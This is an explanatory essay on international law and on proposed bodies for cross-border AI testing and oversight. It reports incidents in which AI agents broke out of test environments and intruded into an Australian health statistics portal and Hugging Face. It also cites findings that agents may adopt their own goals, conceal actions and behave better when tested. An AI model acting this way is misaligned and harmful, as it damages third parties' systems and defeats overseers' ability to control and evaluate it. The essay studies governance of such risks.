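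In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. ICTworks complains that the plan does not specify who will control the data or what will happen when the pilot ends. A rollout on that scale could show whether such tools help patients. If the funders randomly chose which clinics received the AI first, and asked patients for permission to follow their progress, they could reach the 139,000 people that the Nairobi researchers could not.

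## What a state owes others for AI tests on its territory

An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal during a test that the company ran from abroad. Australia had no chance to refuse the test, whereas a Kenyan ethics committee can refuse a foreign AI trial because the researchers need Kenyan patients. Australia now plans to write laws for OpenAI, but it could also ask whether the United States, the company's home state, should have prevented the intrusion.

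International law gives a state two grounds for complaining about an AI test on another state's territory. A state is responsible for what its own officials do. It must also take reasonable care that nobody uses its territory to do serious harm to other states, a duty often called the no-harm rule. Most complaints about AI tests would have to rely on the no-harm rule, since private companies run most of the tests.

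### The no-harm rule, from smelter fumes to the climate

In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled on a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes had damaged land across the border in Washington state. A private company owned the smelter, but the tribunal held that Canada had to make sure the damage stopped. It said that no state has the right "to use or permit the use of its territory" to injure another by fumes, when the harm is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing.

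The International Court of Justice (ICJ) put the rule in more general terms in 1949. Three years earlier, two British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, killing 44 sailors. The court never established who laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had warned nobody. It held that no state may knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights.

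In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on their shared river. The International Court of Justice said that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another's environment, and must assess the likely effects of a risky project beforehand. Argentina could not prove that the one mill in operation had polluted the river unlawfully, but Uruguay had broken its treaty duty to notify Argentina before authorising the mills. A state can therefore break international law by skipping a required procedure, even if no harm follows.

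The ICJ brought these cases together in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion confirms that the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment is customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. An advisory opinion is not binding in itself, but governments and courts give it great weight. This one concerns the environment, so it does not settle whether the same duty covers a computer intrusion.

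### How courts judge due diligence

The no-harm rule requires due diligence, meaning reasonable steps to prevent harm. A state that took them is not responsible if harm happens anyway. The climate opinion describes what courts should look at:

- The state needs laws, procedures and enforcement that cover private operators as well as public ones, and it must watch whether they work.
- It must seek out scientific information about the danger. It may not put off precautions merely because the science is uncertain.
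- International standards count as a yardstick, including some that are not binding.
- Rich states with expert agencies must do more than poor ones.
- Sometimes the state must also assess a project's risks and warn and consult other states.

A state must take more care when the harm is more likely or more serious. The United States and Britain would face a demanding standard for AI because both are rich, have government bodies that test frontier models, and have known since July 2026 that agents can leave a test environment.

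A government cannot excuse its failure to act by saying that its own law gave it no power to do so. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that destroyed Union merchant ships. In the arbitration that followed, Britain argued that it owed only the care governments "ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The tribunal objected in 1872 that Britain had overlooked its obligation to amend its laws if they were insufficient. In 1986, after a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine, the Swiss government accepted responsibility for regulating the industry too loosely. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body of lawyers that drafts and clarifies international law, cites both episodes.

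The *Alabama* ruling has limited authority because the tribunal was applying a treaty that the two governments had written for that dispute. Kenny (2023), a researcher at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, also notes that states never generally accepted its definition of due diligence. The Swiss example supports the same point as the ruling but doesn't have this weakness, because no court forced the admission.

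### Permission, assessment, notice and consultation

The International Law Commission turned the general duty into a procedure in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Suppose a government wants to let a company build a chemical plant near a border. The articles would require the following:

1. The company may not start without the government's permission. Plants that already exist need permission too, and so does any major change to them (Article 6).
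2. Before deciding, the government makes sure that someone has assessed the possible harm to people, property and the environment abroad (Article 7).
3. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the government notifies the states likely to be affected and sends them the technical information behind it. It then waits up to six months for their response before it decides (Article 8).
4. The governments consult in good faith about precautions if any of them asks. The neighbour has no veto, but the government must take its interests into account if it goes ahead (Article 9).

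Neither Britain nor the United States has such a procedure for hazardous AI tests. But the articles are not binding. According to a United Nations introduction to the subject, the General Assembly took note of them. The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no treaty based on them as of 2015. Some of their provisions, such as the duty to assess risks, are customary environmental law.

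They would also fit AI tests badly in places. A chemical plant endangers the countries downwind or downstream, but an agent with open internet access could break into a computer in any country, so a government would have to notify nearly all of them before every such test. Six months is also a long time in this industry. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model six weeks after it began using it internally.

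Under a more practical rule in the Commission's commentary, a government that cannot identify the affected states in advance must notify them once it learns who they are. In the Medicare breach, this rule would have required the US government to tell Australia soon after finding out. The government could have done so only if OpenAI had told it, which American law did not require.

The definition of risk suits AI better. It includes both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. In AISI's July exercise, about one run in twelve went out of bounds, so anyone repeating all 122 runs under the same conditions should expect some agent to do so again. But the harm was slight, and the first part of the definition requires a real, measurable detrimental effect. A government would more likely fall under the second part, if it allowed tests in which an agent had a small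 chance of disabling a hospital network.

### The obstacle of "physical consequences"

The 2001 articles apply only to activities that may cause harm abroad "through their physical consequences". The Commission's main purpose was to exclude harm from economic policy, such as a rise in interest rates that hurts a neighbour's exporters. But under the commentary, the harm must also follow from the physical quality of the activity, "in response to a natural law", and not from someone's later decision. In its example, the articles cover the danger that a store of weapons will blow up by accident, but not the danger that a government will use the weapons.

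An agent's escape from a test resembles the accidental explosion in that nobody decided it should happen. But an intrusion is harder to attribute to a natural law. Fumes damage crops because of chemistry, while an agent gets into a server because of a flaw in the server's software and the goal its developer gave it.

Whether the customary duty applies may depend on what the agent does. If it switched off the cooling in a hospital's medicine store, the harm would be physical, and a lawyer could argue that it doesn't matter that the cause travelled through a cable. The Medicare agent copied and wrote files on a server that held only statistics, which is hardly physical harm. The commentary gives some support to a broader reading, because it cites a 1927 treaty on radio interference among the agreements that imply a duty to assess effects on other states. Costa Rica argued in 2023 that the customary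 duty also covers non-physical harm, including harm done through computers, but few governments have gone that far.

### Whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace

A government that cannot rely on the 2001 articles could instead cite the broader wording of the *Corfu Channel* judgment. States disagree over whether this wording creates a binding duty for cyber operations. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page kept by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects their statements.

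| State or group | Is there a binding duty? | What it says a state must or should do |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes | Act against harmful operations from its territory, for example by shutting down servers on request |
| France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden, Switzerland | Yes | Take reasonable measures, within its means |
| Norway | Yes | Take all reasonable measures to end an operation it knows or should know about, but not monitor everything |
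| African Union | Yes | Take feasible measures, if it knows or should know of the wrongful act |
| Australia | Not stated outright | It "should take reasonable steps" to end a wrongful act it knows of and can stop |
| Canada | Undecided | Take reasonable steps against operations it knows about |
| New Zealand | "Not yet convinced" | If there is a duty, act only on actual knowledge |
| United States | No general duty | It "must take reasonable steps" once another state notifies it |
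| United Kingdom, Israel | No | Follow a voluntary norm |

*Drawing the Cyber Baseline* adds Argentina to the states that reject the duty. The CCDCOE page lists Australia as a supporter, although the word "should" leaves room for doubt.

Kenny argues that no binding duty exists. On this view, due diligence is only a standard of care attached to some other rule, so a lawyer must first find that rule. In *Corfu Channel*, that rule was the right of foreign ships to pass through Albanian waters. In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica massacre, the ICJ warned that the content of a duty to prevent harm varies from one legal instrument to another. Kenny also relies on reports that government experts adopted by consensus at the UN in 2015 and 2021. The reports class the expectation that states will not let their territory be used for cyberattacks as a "voluntary, non-binding" norm. UNIDIR's *Unpacking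 Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, confirms that the UN talks treated such norms separately from international law.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, takes the opposing view, as do scholars in an Oxford University project, who argue that even without one general rule, states already have a patchwork of duties to protect others from online harm.

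Kenny is right that the *Corfu Channel* judgment cannot support the whole argument by itself. But the African Union, with its 55 member states, declared the duty binding in January 2024, a month after Kenny's article appeared, and Austria and the Czech Republic set out similar positions later that year. These statements are evidence that many governments now consider themselves legally bound. Customary law also requires consistent practice, and there is little of it. UN negotiators did not resolve the question. In the final talks in July 2025, the EU, Switzerland and Canada complained that the draft report neglected due diligence, according to Digital Watch, and EU Cyber Direct's *A new era in cyber diplomacy* found that the finished report made limited progress on how international law applies.

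The United States rejects a general duty but accepts that a notified state must respond. An affected state that gave the United States formal and specific notice could therefore cite this position to argue that Washington must respond.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's own

A state is not legally responsible for everything its companies do. The Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission also finished in 2001, set out when private conduct counts as the state's own. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006) reprints them.

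A company's conduct can count as the state's if the law gives the company governmental powers, as when a private firm runs a prison. It can also count as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts apply the control test strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the crimes of the Nicaraguan rebels it had paid, armed and trained, because it had not controlled the operations in which they committed them. A state can also adopt conduct as its own afterwards, as Iran did when its leaders endorsed the students' 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran.

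None of this covers OpenAI's test in June, because the company set the task for its own research. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic that month showed that the department could make a developer withdraw a model, but the power to stop a company differs from control over a particular test. This would change if a federal agency hired a developer to run hacking tests and specified how to run them. If CAISI ran the test itself, the United States would be in the position Britain was in with AISI.

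It makes little difference to the state's responsibility that the agent acted on its own initiative. A state remains responsible when an official exceeds instructions, so it would be odd if handing the work to software relieved it. The relevant conduct is that of the people who set up and ran the software. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, similarly says in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy "always begins with something a human hands it".

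Legal scholarship on AI and state responsibility has mostly dealt with the armed forces. In the *Leiden Journal of International Law* in 2023, Bérénice Boutin examined state responsibility for using military AI wrongly and for failing to ensure, while developing or buying a system, that it complies with international law. The second idea carries over to civilian tests because it concerns what officials did before anything went wrong.

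### A claim against Britain over AISI's test

If a state brought a claim against Britain because AISI's agents had targeted its residents, it would have to show that the conduct was attributable to Britain and breached an obligation Britain owed to that state.

The conduct was Britain's because AISI is part of its government. Britain could not defend itself by saying it never meant to attack anyone, because state responsibility does not generally require intent, though Kenny notes that this depends on the particular rule. Britain also could not easily argue that events were beyond its control, since AISI chose to leave the internet access on.

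The claim would probably fail because no rule was broken. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs requires coercion of that state, and trying to slip bad code past a volunteer maintainer does not coerce a state. The other possible basis is sovereignty. France holds that a foreign state organ breaches French sovereignty if it produces effects on French territory by digital means, so France would have a plausible claim if one of the people the agents approached lived there. Britain has argued since 2018 that no such separate rule exists for cyberspace. The United States, where GitHub is based, has said that entering computers on another state's territory does not always break international law, which would make it awkward for the United States to bring a claim.

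The no-harm rule would not help much, because AISI found no resulting damage. A claim that Britain failed to assess the risk is stronger. The Commission's test is what a properly informed observer would have known at the time. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, so the danger of combining disabled filters with internet access was public knowledge four days before AISI's tests began on 25 July. But this claim depends on a duty to assess the risk of a cyber test, and Britain does not accept that due diligence is binding in cyber matters.

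### A claim against the United States over the Medicare portal

OpenAI's conduct was not America's, so Australia would have to argue that the United States failed to take care. Assume that the company ran the test on American soil. Australia would need to establish five things:

1. *The duty binds the United States.* Washington denies that there is a general duty, and Australia's own statement does not clearly assert one.
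2. *The intrusion infringed an Australian right.* A private company does not normally violate another state's sovereignty. Supporters of the duty answer that it exists to cover private hackers, and the server belonged to the Australian government, so Australia has a fair argument here.
3. *The harm was serious.* This is the weakest point. According to TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*, the Australian government said that the agent had not reached individual medical data or compromised the system. Denmark, which supports the duty, excludes "inconveniences or minor disruptions".
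4. *The United States knew or should have known.* Nothing on the public record suggests that any American official knew of the breach in June. The African Union points out that control of territory does not by itself prove knowledge, which the ICJ also said in *Corfu Channel*.
5. *The United States did not take reasonable steps.* Australia could do best on this point. No federal law required anyone to review the test or report the breach, and under the *Alabama* ruling and the climate opinion a gap in the law is no excuse.

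The claim would therefore fail on the third and fourth points even if the ICJ accepted the duty. Australia also could not sue there without American consent, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Some supporters of the duty, such as Switzerland and Denmark, say an injured state may respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the other state comply. Australia is unlikely to take countermeasures against a close ally over a statistics portal. It took its complaint to the company, and Albanese told reporters that Australia had voiced "extreme concern" to Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

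A similar breach in 2027 would give Australia a better case. The United States now knows what these agents can do, and Live Science reports that OpenAI has since said its agents have affected dozens of third parties. Under the climate opinion, acts that are minor in isolation can together create a risk of significant harm, although the opinion concerned greenhouse gases. Washington could point to the White House Accord, under which developers promised to stop unintended hacking. But the opinion calls for rules with effective enforcement, which the Accord lacks.

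Any of these claims could fail, leaving the victim to pay for repairs. One solution is to require compensation without proof of carelessness. The Commission's 2006 principles on allocating loss, which the General Assembly also noted, recommend that states make operators of hazardous activities liable on that basis. Under a 1972 space treaty, the state itself must pay for damage on the ground from an object it launches, regardless of fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after a nuclear-powered satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978. The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should similarly be liable for serious harm from autonomous weapons, even if nobody intended it. These schemes avoid disputes over precautions but not over harm, and the 2006 principles, too, are limited to physical consequences.

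### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, produced the only treaty devoted to AI that is meant to bind states across several continents. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the EU signed on the first day. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three from Council members, and it had not reached that number by the end of 2025. Australia took part in the negotiations but had not signed by then.

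The convention asks states to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state may choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention also has exemptions that bear directly on hazardous tests:

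- It leaves out national defence entirely, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those must still respect international law.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

If the convention were in force, AISI's exercise would fall within its general scope, because AISI is a public authority. It is doubtful that the research exemption would cover any model that customers could already use. Britain might still invoke national security, since AISI tests models' hacking skills partly to protect it.

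The Medicare test would be easier to exempt because OpenAI never meant to release the model, and Australia would have to show that a break-in at a portal without personal records could have interfered with human rights. One provision, Article 25, would still apply to an exempt test. It requires the parties to exchange information "as appropriate" about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. This is the closest the convention comes to a duty to warn, but it lets each government judge what is appropriate and sets no deadline.

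## International bodies for reviewing AI

Under the Council of Europe's convention, each government would still decide how closely to review its companies and what to tell other countries. An international body could check those decisions. It could assess the science, test models jointly with national institutes, audit national regulators, or inspect and license developers itself. International groups of experts now assess the science every year, and national institutes have sometimes tested models together. Nobody audits national AI regulators, and no international inspector has the right to enter a developer's offices. Aviation, nuclear energy and shipping have had outside inspection for decades, and each has dealt with a problem that AI also poses.

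### Assessing the science

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. The Assembly's resolution creating the panel, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it the task of synthesising existing research on non-military AI. The panel's annual report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the panel can publish shorter briefs when it sees a need. The resolution gives it no right to test a model or demand a company's records.

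The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* in July 2026. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that the institutions needed for independent assessment "remain embryonic". It cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

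On 21 September 2026 the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on the intrusion into Hugging Face. It concluded that three conditions for losing control of an AI had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson, according to the brief, was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

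The brief came out two months after OpenAI said its models were responsible, which is fast for an international body. No government approves the AI panel's text, whereas governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, and each round of those reports takes six years or more. But the AI panel depends on what companies publish or agree to share, and Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has had to encourage frontier labs to engage with the panel.

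The *International AI Safety Report* predates the UN panel. Governments commissioned it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain's AISI provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominate advisers. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks from the most capable models to complement the UN panel's work, and they make no policy recommendations.

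They found that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use. This affects every other kind of review. For example, an international inspector who tested a model might see it behave better than it would in real use.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. This helps the two groups avoid duplicating work, but a government that distrusts his judgment is likely to distrust both.

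### Testing models together

In San Francisco in November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. A year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no treaty and no power over developers. Its members ran three joint exercises in its first year.

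| Exercise | What the institutes tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, accuracy and several languages | Small differences in set-up made scores harder to compare |
| Early 2025 | Two open models in ten languages, with over 6,000 translated prompts about five kinds of harm | Safeguards varied between languages, and so did the reliability of AI systems that graded the answers |
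| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Mostly how to design such tests, since the methods were immature |

These findings are modest but useful, because a government cannot rely on a foreign institute's result until it knows that the same test gives roughly the same score in London and Tokyo. The exercises relied heavily on models that anyone could download, so they avoided the hardest problem in joint testing, which is getting access to models.

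Britain and the United States had gone further on their own in late 2024, when their AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, while the best earlier model used for comparison solved 35%.

This cooperation depends on American consent. In September 2026, AISI temporarily lost access to the newest models. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that US authorities wanted to review the models first, according to Business Standard. Other institutes in the network have less to offer American developers than AISI does. The network can still test models whose weights are public, which now include many of the best Chinese models, without the developers' cooperation or Beijing's permission.

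### Auditing national regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, leaves airline inspection to national authorities and audits those authorities. The audits have been compulsory for members since 1999. Auditors work through several hundred questions, such as whether the authority can legally ground an aircraft, has enough qualified inspectors, and follows up on the problems they find. Each country gets a percentage score, and the world average is about 70%. If a country fails to correct a serious danger promptly, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern" about it.

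In 2015 auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) found that Thailand had not properly checked the airlines it had licensed. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and ICAO published a warning in June. In December the US aviation regulator downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. The US regulator did not restore the country's rating until 2025. Foreign governments imposed the penalty by refusing new flights, and ICAO never fined anyone.

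Auditing AI regulators would have a major advantage over testing models, because the auditors would not need access to a model. They could ask whether any authority can stop a test or require a developer to report a break-in, and publish the answers. An audit of the United States in June 2026 would have revealed the gap that let the Medicare breach go unreported.

The comparison with aviation fails in several ways. ICAO audits countries against thousands of agreed standards, but governments have agreed on hardly any for frontier AI. Most countries have no AI regulator to audit. Airlines need permission to land in a foreign country, whereas users in most countries can reach a foreign chatbot without their government's approval, so a bad audit would have fewer consequences. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, and a country that depended on these developers' models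 would hesitate to punish either government.

Good audit scores do not guarantee good decisions. The United States has scored well above average, yet its aviation regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Countries can audit one another without a treaty. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it issued 40 recommendations within a year. Its members review one another, and it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks more cautious about dealing with them. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, told TechCentral that such bodies worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

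### Inspecting nuclear material

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has compared the AI institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors.

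Each country declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then count and weigh the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. They work to defined quantities, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly enough for a country to make one bomb. The IAEA makes around 3,000 inspections and other visits a year and covers about 1,300 facilities and other locations.

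After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit undeclared places, sometimes at a day's notice. About 140 countries now apply it. The IAEA cannot punish a country that cheats, but its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. North Korea announced that it was leaving the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

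Some nuclear safeguards could work for AI. Governments could count the specialised chips that the largest training runs need, and inspectors could monitor them in data centres. But chips have many lawful uses, so a data centre full of them is much weaker evidence of a violation than a missing kilogram of plutonium. Copying a finished model is also harder to detect than stealing a fuel rod, because it takes minutes and nothing goes missing from an inventory.

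Counting chips would also have missed the dangerous tests of 2026. AISI's hacking exercise used very little computing compared with training a frontier model. An inspector would need access to the tester's logs to learn about such a test.

The greatest weakness of modelling an AI agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, including the United States and China, accept some inspections voluntarily. If an AI agency copied that arrangement, it could not require inspections in the United States or China, which build most frontier models.

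The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent on this point. The United States and China have both joined it, and its inspectors regularly visit private chemical plants in both countries.

### Inspecting foreign ships

In 1978 the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. An American company controlled the ship, but it sailed under the Liberian flag, so Liberia was responsible for supervising its safety. Many shipowners still register their ships in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, whose registries together hold more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage.

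European governments could not make Liberia stricter, but they could inspect its ships when they docked. In 1982, 14 maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, under which port officials check foreign ships against international safety conventions. It now covers most of maritime Europe and Canada. The system works as follows:

- Inspectors record their results in a shared database, so that a ship that passes in Rotterdam doesn't usually face the same inspection in Le Havre.
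- Ships with poor records get an inspection about every six months, and the safest wait two years or more.
- Officials can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. They make about 17,000 inspections a year and detain around 4% of the ships.
- The authorities publish white, grey and black lists of flags. A ship under a poorly rated flag that they detain repeatedly can lose access to every port in the region.
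- They apply the conventions even to ships from countries that never ratified them.

This last rule, called "no more favourable treatment", is the most useful for AI because a country gains nothing by staying out of the agreement. Without American or Chinese permission, Canada, Germany and Singapore could agree on tests that every frontier model must pass before a company sells it in any of the three countries, and could share the results.

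Foreign governments would need American cooperation to test American models. A port inspector can board a ship, but officials in Ottawa can examine only what OpenAI gives them, and Washington can forbid the transfer. Ships also have to come into port, whereas people in any country can download a model whose weights are on a public website without any official checking it. Like any rule on sales, a system modeled on port inspection would also miss models that a developer never sells.

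### Licensing by an international body

International bodies rarely license companies directly, but the International Seabed Authority does so for minerals on the deep ocean floor, which belongs to no country. It has granted about 30 exploration contracts. A private company needs a member state to sponsor it, and that state must make sure the company follows the rules. AI licensing could use the same arrangement, with the developer's home state as its sponsor.

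The International Seabed Authority spent years failing to agree on rules for commercial mining, and the United States never joined the convention that governs it. In April 2025 the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the US government for permission to mine international waters instead. An AI licensing body that worked slowly and did not include a major country would invite developers to seek that country's permission in the same way. They could do so more easily than miners because software is easier to move than a ship.

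### What governments and companies proposed in 2026

The *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* has the most signatories. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched it on 21 September with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the signatories, who include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

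The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give qualified evaluators enough access. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the call is not binding, specifies no thresholds and does not establish an agency. The word "explore" commits the signatories to very little, although their demand for testing and evaluator access would be strict if they enacted it domestically.

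On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France convened about 50 leaders, researchers and executives, many of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities and loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Developers promised to accept qualified independent evaluators and to maintain a way to shut down their models. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

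The German news agency dpa, in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, listed six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Of these, only France was missing from the September list. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the call. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

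In Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reported that he suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

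The UN already has a process that might carry it forward, the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created alongside the scientific panel. Before or soon after the Dialogue meets in New York in 2027, its chairs are due to negotiate "common understandings" among governments for a wider review of UN digital policy. The Assembly may also decide in that review whether the panel continues.

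In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a body resembling the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation funded by the American securities industry and supervised by a federal agency. Frontier developers would pay for the body, but independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, all models sold in the United States would have to pass them, including foreign and open ones. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the plan, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

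The body Hassabis proposed would be American, but its decisions would affect every country that uses American models. TechCentral observed that the plan gives African governments no voice on the board and does not explain how the body would make Chinese developers take part.

| Proposal | Support | Missing | What it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body, July | The heads of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI; a qualified welcome from xAI's | Anthropic's chief prefers an agency; no known Chinese support | Nobody at first; later, every frontier model sold in the US |
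| Call for Control, 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | US, China, Britain, France | Nobody |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries; companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | US, China, Britain, Japan | Signatories, by voluntary promises |
| Guterres's framework, 23 November | The UN Secretary-General | No text for states to sign yet | Depends on what states negotiate |

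The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that Google and Meta were also absent from the Paris Call. Google's absence is odd because the head of its AI laboratory had called for independent testing four months earlier.

### The American and Chinese positions

The United States opposes giving an international body authority over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the scientific panel, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to a United Nations record. The American delegate, quoted by the Inquirer, told the Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She complained that the UN had chosen the members without enough transparency.

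Guterres replied that he had picked the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed the applications. The panel includes two Chinese members and one Russian, but also two Americans, and its Iranian member has taught at Carnegie Mellon University. Since the panel cannot regulate anyone, the vote was mainly a warning about what might follow. In September, President Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". But the US administration still cooperates with foreign bodies in some cases, and shares models with AISI on condition that American officials look at them first.

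China supports a larger role for the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Chinese officials usually present AI governance as a matter of equal access to technology as well as safety. China signed the Bletchley summit's declaration in 2023 but is not a member of the institutes' network, and it did not sign the September call or the Paris Call. It has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors examine a Chinese developer, so it is unclear whether its support for international governance would extend to accepting such inspections.

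On 20 September, four days before a planned meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping, senior US and Chinese officials promised further discussions on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Some experts mentioned by Fortune (2026) favour a deal with mutual limits and verification, like those on nuclear arms. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Inspectors can count missiles, but nobody has yet shown how to verify what a rival's model can do without examining the model itself.

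### The argument for an international reviewer

The case for an international reviewer has four premises:

1. AI work in one country can seriously harm people in another.
2. The home country's own review will not reliably prevent this.
3. The affected countries cannot make up the difference by acting separately.
4. An international body would do better, at a price its members would accept.

The summer's intrusions only partly support the first premise. They crossed borders easily, but the known damage was slight. The UN panel argues that a local failure could spread across borders, which is reasonable but still a forecast.

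The second premise has better evidence. No American law required anyone to review the Medicare test beforehand, and when the US government acted against Anthropic's models in June, it protected Americans by cutting off foreigners' access. A strict American statute would weaken this premise considerably, since the agency best placed to inspect OpenAI is American, though that agency would still answer to American voters.

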